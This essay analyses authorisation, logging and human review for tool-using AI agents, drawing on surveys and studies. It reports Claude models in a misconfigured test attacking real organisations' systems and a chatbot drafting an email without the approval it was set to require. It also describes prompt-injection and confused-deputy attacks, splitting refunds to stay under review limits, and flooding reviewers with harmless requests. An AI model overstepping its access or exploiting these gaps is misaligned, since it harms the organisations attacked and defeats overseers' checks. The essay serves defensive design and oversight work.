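An administrator can usually export an agent's permissions in an afternoon. Actions leave evidence only if someone logs them. The shop's agent makes about 4.4 million calls a year, so an inspector could read only a small sample of the logs. The inspector would probably learn more by sending a $640 refund through a test account to see whether it is held for a clerk.

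### Checking every call

Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that a system should authorise each tool call separately instead of trusting a credential issued at the start. A prompt or safety training doesn't count as an enforcement point, because the model would be enforcing the rules on itself. Training can reduce the number of bad requests, but independent software must be able to refuse the rest.

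That software can sit in at least six places:

| Place | What software there can check | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the model | The tool and the values in the call | Calls that reach the tool by another route |
| In the program that runs the agent | The whole task so far | Work that passes to a different system |
| Around a single tool | The tool and the values in the call | The tool's hidden side effects |
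| In front of the tool's server | The credential, the operation and the record | The task, and whether a stranger's text prompted the call |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Whether a payment or email suits the task |
| At the service itself | The operation and the account | Often, everything about the requester except who holds the credential |

Software close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent can bypass it more easily. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. Software at the mail service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient, so it has to refuse all outside mail or let this message through. The program that runs the agent can record that the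 request came from a stranger's text, but it can't stop a message that is sent without going through it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. The shop could check emails in the program that runs its agent and have the payment company check refunds.

Many companies lack such checks. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, a survey branded by the security vendor Netskope, only 23% of organisations said they enforce AI security at the point of action. Another 31% rely mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and 11% have nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks the action, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. Human approval can work as well as automatic blocking,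 but only if the agent must wait for approval before it acts.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

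Agents are prone to the same mistake. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but doesn't mention that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent presents a valid credential, and the payment service pays. An inspector who read the permission lists would find nothing wrong, because the finance agent is supposed to make payments.

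One remedy is to attach the limits of the task to every request. In the calendar assistant example, software blocks the salary lookup because the user asked only for a summary of meetings, so it doesn't need to detect that the planted line is an attack. The shop's rule that the database returns only the signed-in customer's records works similarly.

Enforcement is harder for open-ended tasks. A standard token can carry a permission such as "send email", but it normally doesn't record which task the email serves or who should receive it. Someone has to translate "sort out this complaint" into limits that a mail service can check, and if the model does the translating, an attacker may be able to influence the translation. Surapani and colleagues list this as an open problem.

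### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent hands the payment to a second agent. If the user then cancels, the second agent should immediately lose its authority to pay. Surapani and colleagues, who give this example, found no standard mechanism for revoking that authority mid-task.

Most credentials expire after a set time, whatever happens to the task, so a token might still be valid at step 47 of a task whose purpose changed at step 40. Withdrawing the first agent's token may not be enough, because other agents may have their own credentials, copies of the data or calls waiting to run.

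Delays can matter even with one agent. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the shop's tokens last an hour and the shop revokes the agent's access just after a renewal, the agent could keep making calls for almost an hour, or about 500 calls at its average rate. The payment company could prevent this by checking a list of revoked tokens before each refund, which would add a short delay.

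Surapani and colleagues recommend separate states for agents that are registered, active, suspended and retired. A firm could then suspend an agent without deleting the records an investigator needs. Companies seem unprepared to do this. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity, and reported a lack of confidence that they could stop an AI system quickly. An inspector could test a company by revoking an agent's credential partway through a task on a test system, then timing how long the agent's calls keep succeeding.

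### NIST's unfinished work

A technical standard to check against would help inspectors, but NIST, the US standards agency, has not yet produced one for agents' identity and authorisation. It published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues as a draft on 5 February 2026. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a November conference session.

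The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" that month. (NIST now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the concept paper's "AI".) NIST has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it reviews new feedback on a rolling basis. It has not settled the project's scope or decided whether to build a demonstration.

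Industry standards are also incomplete. Surapani and colleagues reviewed them as they stood on 16 August 2026. A July revision of MCP, the format that connects many agents to their tools, lets an agent start with narrow access and request more when an operation needs it. But it covers only the link between the agent's software and a tool server, so it doesn't control what happens when one agent passes work to another. MCP's access rules also build on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft at the time.

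A regulator could still require results without prescribing a technology. For example, a firm might have to show that it can refuse a forbidden call, cut off an agent within a minute, and trace a payment to the person who requested the task.

### How permission triggers fail

A permission trigger works only for agents the inspector knows about. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their systems. It also found that 54% of organisations had between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, and that only 15% could name an owner for more than three-quarters of their agents. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome controls encourage people to create agents in secret, so registration should be quick.

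Written permissions may also understate what a known agent can reach, as with the shop's database login that also opens the payroll. Firms can misjudge how much access their agents have. Cequence, which sells security software, reports that most respondents to its survey were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% followed least privilege.

A written list is even less informative for computer-use tools, because it might say only that the agent may operate a browser. When an agent uses a payment tool, the call includes the amount as a number. A computer-use agent might send only an instruction to click at a certain point on the screen, so software running alongside the model would have to interpret the page to learn that the click approves a $640 refund. The payment company still receives the amount and can enforce a limit, but if the agent uses a clerk's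 login, the company may not be able to tell the agent from the clerk. The shop should therefore give the agent its own account with its own cap.

Delegation creates another gap. The shop's agent might have no access to the payroll but could ask a personnel agent that does. Ideally, each agent would pass on only part of its authority. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents, one agent instead calls another under the permissions of its assigned role. Surapani and colleagues compared that service with two other arrangements and found that none narrowed authority at each handover. The weakest, an invented example of a workflow across two companies with no shared identity system or logs, met none of their seven requirements. An inspector therefore needs a map of which agents can call which others, and should assess what they can reach together.

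### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how far an agent's actual access can differ from its description. Anthropic was testing Claude models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. It told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

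Anthropic first reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. After a fuller assessment, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it and carried on.

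A permission trigger based on the written description would have classed these tests as having no internet access. An inspector could have found the mistake by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, although it says Claude should behave well when other safeguards fail. A test-result trigger would probably not have helped, because Anthropic's pre-release testing had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

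The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But any firm could easily make the same mistake of misconfiguring a network. In the separate incident that UK AISI reported, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a check of the connection would have found nothing wrong.

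### Open access and improper purpose

The US Supreme Court had to choose between judging a police officer's access to a database and judging his purpose in using it. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was entitled to search the database for his work. An acquaintance who was cooperating with the FBI paid him to look up a licence plate. Prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer.

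In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. The Court described the question as whether the gates are up or down. People who use access they do have for an improper purpose do not break that part of the law.

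The Court's reasons were partly practical. If purpose determined whether access was illegal, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy could be committing a crime, and guilt might depend on how the employer had worded the policy. Justice Thomas dissented, comparing Van Buren to a valet who may park a car but not joyride in it.

The decision gives some support to basing duties for agents on access. An inspector can check whether the shop's database login gives access to the payroll. To establish why the agent opened it, the inspector would have to interpret prompts and the model's stated reasoning, which was unreliable in Anthropic's incidents.

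But the Court was interpreting one phrase in one law. Legislators can still attach duties to what an agent does with the access it has, and laws on fraud and privacy may apply to the misuse. The Court also left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether contracts and policies can too. If the shop told its agent to stay out of the payroll but left the login open, *Van Buren* would not settle whether the payroll was off limits. The case also does not settle whose intent matters when an agent chooses the search, because Van Buren ran the search himself.

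### Incomplete logs

An action trigger depends on records of what agents do, and many firms can't produce complete ones. Much of the press coverage of this problem in October and November 2026 came from one survey by the security company Illumio. Illumio's *The Newsroom* lists the original press release, *70% of Organizations Now Delegate Human Decisions to AI*. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Only 49% of their organisations could fully see and audit every action an agent took, and 70% let AI make decisions that had required human approval a year earlier.

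*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems. The much lower figure for auditing every action suggests that firms have a general picture but can't necessarily reconstruct a particular incident. The exact percentages deserve some caution because respondents were assessing their own firms and Illumio sells products that restrict connections between systems.

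Lagonsin reports that 69% of the survey's respondents thought limiting AI's access mattered more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter chose a defined list of what AI may do as one of their two main controls. The survey also found that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An agent with that power could make an inspector's permission list out of date within minutes.

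Even a complete list of calls may not show who was responsible for them. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They recommend recording the original task, each handover between agents, the values in the call, the sources that influenced it, and the software's decision. A log this detailed contains personal data, so firms have to restrict who can read it and how long they keep it.

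The log should also make tampering detectable. One way is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters an old entry must then recalculate every later code, so an auditor who has a copy of the latest code can detect the change. But this method can't reveal a call that nobody logged. To find unlogged refunds at the shop, an inspector could compare the agent's log with the payment company's records. If the log contains 390 refunds for a day and the payment company processed 400, ten weren't logged.

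Even complete logs can be hard to search. Anthropic found the first three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of its tests, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that also showed internet access. A fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found no other cases as severe. It also tested new software that monitors models' written reasoning. The software missed one of the incidents because it relied on the model's reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. An inspector should therefore compare the agent's account with records from the systems it used.

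### Splitting large actions

An attacker can avoid the clerk's check on refunds above $500 by requesting several smaller refunds, and an agent might do the same after a refusal.

US banking law already deals with the same trick. Banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so some customers made several smaller deposits instead. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring. The ban applies even if the money is legal and the deposits fall on different days. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday breaks the law if the aim was to avoid the report, but not if the money simply came in that way.

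The banking rules contain three remedies that could work for agents:

- Banks must add together cash deposits made by or for the same person on the same business day, if they know of the connection. The shop's software could similarly total the refunds for each order, customer and card.
- Banks must report certain suspicious transactions even when they fall below $10,000. The shop could alert a clerk to a run of refunds just under $500.
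- The ban on structuring punishes deliberate evasion. A law on agents could similarly penalise a firm that designs its agent to split payments and avoid review.

The total should matter most for agents, because it works without proof of intent, which is difficult to get even with people. In 1994 the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement later the same year. If an agent splits a refund by itself, there may be no person whose intent a court could examine.

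If the shop totals refunds only by day, an attacker could take $480 every day and collect $14,400 in 30 days without triggering a check, so the shop should add a monthly total. It should also total refunds across all its agents. Someone who uses many accounts and cards could still stay below each individual total, but the $30,000 daily cap on the agent's payment credential would limit their combined refunds. This cap resembles the credit limits that brokers must enforce under Rule 15c3-5.

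False alarms are a risk here too. A small business might regularly deposit just under $10,000 because it takes in that much, and a customer might return several items separately because they arrived on different days. In 2019, Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize money for structuring, after the agency had taken funds from businesses that had earned them legally. A shop should therefore review a suspicious pattern of refunds before closing a customer's account.

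Information is much harder to total than money. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts might work out a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what its task needs. A cruder option is to limit how many records the agent can read in a session. The shop's agent rarely needs more than one customer's records to answer a complaint, so a low limit would interfere little with its work.

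## Whether people can review what the triggers send them

Software can enforce a limit on records consistently, thousands of times a day. When a rule sends a call to a clerk instead, the clerk has to find time to read it and be attentive enough to notice what is wrong with it.

### Hours of review

At 30 seconds a review, the shop's daily load depends on which calls the rule covers:

| Calls reviewed | Number per day | Clerk's time |
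| --- | --- | --- |
| Every call | 12,000 | 100 hours |
| All emails and refunds | 1,400 | 11 hours 40 minutes |
| Refunds above $500, and emails sent after the agent has read someone else's record | 50 | 25 minutes |

Reviewing every call would take more than 12 clerks working eight-hour shifts without a break. Reviewing all emails and refunds would take about one and a half clerks, and reviewing the targeted set would take about 5% of one clerk's day.

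But clerks may not spend 30 seconds on each call. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) timed people who had to approve 18 actions by a simulated assistant and found that they took about eight seconds per action. At that pace, the 1,400 emails and refunds would take about three hours. The faster pace would help the shop only if its clerks still caught the harmful calls.

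### How people answer requests

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who have used agents that ask for permission longer than most other workers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same habits. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose more than one answer:

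| What respondents said | Share |
| --- | --- |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

The last row is encouraging for action triggers, because it suggests that people save their attention for riskier requests. But time pressure can override this. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything the agent produced.

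The volunteers were describing their own behaviour and probably overstated how careful they were. In a separate question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company later gave a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Finding out what reviewers miss requires showing them a request they should refuse.

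In the study that tested its automated check, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Testers refused only six of the commands that the automated check missed. Having these testers review the commands it let through would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

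Anthropic ran this study to support making the automated check its default. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so a clerk who knows the shop's customers might do much better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

If the result is even roughly right for refunds and emails, the shop's clerk would approve most of the harmful calls sent for review. The targeted set of 50 includes both of the day's harmful calls, but if the clerk refused only 13.6% of harmful calls, the rule would stop about one of the eight made every four days.

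### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that reviewers who do this stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they fail to notice when the output is wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering so many requests that approving becomes a reflex. Automation bias could affect a reviewer on the first request of the day, whereas fatigue takes time to build up.

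Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, found signs of automation bias and infer that many people believe an agent even when it is wrong. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding what data it could share for tasks such as booking a flight. Some requests included data the task did not need. Participants who wrongly thought this data was necessary shared it 78% of the time, compared with 38% for those who recognised that it was unnecessary.

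*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models approval fatigue. In the model, a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. When Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending only some. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 39%.

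Under the same assumptions, if a clerk at the shop has a capacity of 50 and does not recover during the day, reviewing all 1,400 emails and refunds would catch about 24% of the harmful ones, while reviewing only the targeted 50 would catch them all.

Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions for review and the reviewer's capacity is 25, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the software sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. Someone could try this on the shop by sending many ordinary complaints before a fraudulent one.

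Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so the exact figures mean little. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks especially optimistic, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A long run of prompts therefore can't explain most of their failures.

Some review failures happen because the request leaves out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, usually because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent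 run whatever code the script contains. Fewer requests would not have helped those users. The shop's clerk would also need to see the complaint, the order and the price paid beside the proposed refund.

### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA recommends that companies audit their human oversight and suggests two signals to check. One is the override rate, or how often people reject or change what an agent proposes. IMDA warns that a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. The other is response time, since very quick answers may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

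The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests should be refused. A clerk who makes no mistakes has an override rate equal to the trigger's precision, which is 4% for the targeted 50 calls and 0.14% for all 1,400 emails and refunds. The second rate would look like rubber-stamping. A clerk who refused 4% of requests at random would have a rate that looked acceptable but would miss nearly all the requests that should be refused. The rate is more useful for spotting a change, such as a fall from 4% to 1% when neither the agent nor the rule has changed.

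Response time can also be a misleading measure of how carefully people review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the comments they wrote on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Both changes suggest less scrutiny. But the median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 in the second. Yu and colleagues think the code was probably waiting in a longer queue, but a manager who watched only response times might have concluded that reviewers were taking more care.

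A company should therefore start timing a review when the reviewer opens the request. Even then, the recorded time would be how long the request was on the screen, and the reviewer could have spent some of that time on the phone.

The study also can't show that the reviewers were wrong to approve more, because Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly and the agents may have improved. They favour habituation as the explanation, partly because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

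IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This could identify one clerk who approves everything, but not a whole team that has grown careless.

The shop can plant fake requests to measure how often the clerk catches wrongful refunds. It could mix one into each day's requests, use software to block its payment, and count how many the clerk refuses. After 30 days, a clerk who had refused 27 of the 30 fakes would have a catch rate of 90%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The fakes have to resemble real fraud, and the shop needs a written standard for which refunds are wrongful, because reviewers may judge the same request differently. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe and another rated only 45 safe.

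Planted refunds would also fix a weakness in the shop's 15-day trial. A clean record on 6,000 refunds supports an error rate below one in 2,000 only if the clerk notices every mistake. If the clerk notices half, the record supports only a rate below one in 1,000. If the clerk notices 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it supports only a rate below about one in 270.

If the catch rate is poor, the shop can change who reviews and when. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and not assigning review to anyone who benefits from an approval. The last recommendation would exclude a clerk whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly.

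### Alternatives to asking each time

The products people use offer few good alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 papers and systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Many aimed to demand little of the user, define permissions with mathematical precision, or enforce them with predictable software instead of an AI model's judgment, but none fully achieved all three.

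Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the agent still created an email draft without asking, and later explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for its remote browser. Companies change these products often, so some details may be out of date.

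People could instead approve a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, though they may reject one because they prefer a different design, not because they have spotted a danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review as one way to move beyond simple approval and rejection. It also cites Microsoft's argument to US standards officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

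Approving a plan instead of each step saves the most time when a task has many steps. A programmer might approve one plan instead of 200 edits, but the shop's tasks are short. If each of its 1,000 daily emails closes one complaint, approving a plan for each complaint would still take 8 hours 20 minutes. The agent also writes its plan before it has read everything, so software has to keep it to the plan when a planted message tells it to do something else.

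Another alternative is to set limits in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. Another saw only the ten that an AI reviewer had flagged, which included all seven that went beyond the request. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

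| Who decided | Excess actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, every time | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

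Yan can't explain why this group approved more often. The comparison with the AI reviewer is less certain than the one with approving everything, because its result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Excess actions were not necessarily harmful. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

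The experiment still suggests that a limit saves reviewers' attention only if it settles a decision in advance. The daily cap on the shop's refunds does this, but the instruction "Ask me about spending" leaves the decision for later.

People can also set limits that are far too loose. Anthropic found that about half of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run.

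### Predicting the answer

Software could also learn a person's preferences and answer on their behalf. Wu and colleagues built such a system from their participants' choices. It combined a language model, which used a person's earlier decisions and some facts about that person, with a recommender, which drew on people who had made similar choices. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, and the system always predicted answers that had been held back from its training.

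The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people refused, and it would have refused 14.8% of those they granted. When the researchers counted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered just 26% of requests, so people would still have had to answer the rest themselves.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because participants granted 69% of the requests in the data, so a system that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's past decisions, this system was right 66.9% of the time. A history of one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. The test also excluded every "ask me next time" answer, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

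Accuracy here means agreement with the user, and users make mistakes. Participants shared data that was unnecessary for a task much more often than they withheld necessary data. A system that copied them perfectly would overshare too. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. If the shop trained a predictor on a tired clerk's afternoon decisions, the predictor would learn to approve nearly everything.

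Prediction from past habits suits questions of taste, such as whether someone minds sharing their travel dates. But the clerk's past habits are weak evidence of whether the shop owes a customer $640, because that is a question of fact.

### Asking once

Supporters of permission triggers reply that a company can assess each agent once instead of reviewing its calls one by one. In the company with 200 agents, 40 have a risky combination of permissions. If assessing each of the 40 took two working days, the company would spend 640 hours a year. If each of them instead sent a clerk 50 calls a day, and the clerk spent 30 seconds on each call, the reviews would take about 6,100 hours a year. The assessor can also spend a whole morning on one agent.

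The objection is that the person who approves an agent at the start knows the least about it, because nobody has yet seen how it behaves with real customers or what people will ask it to do. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent given access to a whole workspace to change one project had changed others too. Michael and Roesner criticise systems that treat a one-time decision as valid for all future circumstances. Only six of the 21 systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

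An assessor can set a payment cap when approving the agent on the first day, because the cap works however the agent behaves. The decision to let the agent issue refunds unsupervised should wait for the trial, because until then the assessor can't know how often the agent will refund the wrong customer.

Asking someone once for lasting permission is least reliable in the middle of a busy day. Anthropic reports that 62% of its coding agent's users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" may be tired and has seen only one example of what it allows. The shop could leave that option off the clerk's approval screen and send any request for wider access to the manager responsible for the agent.
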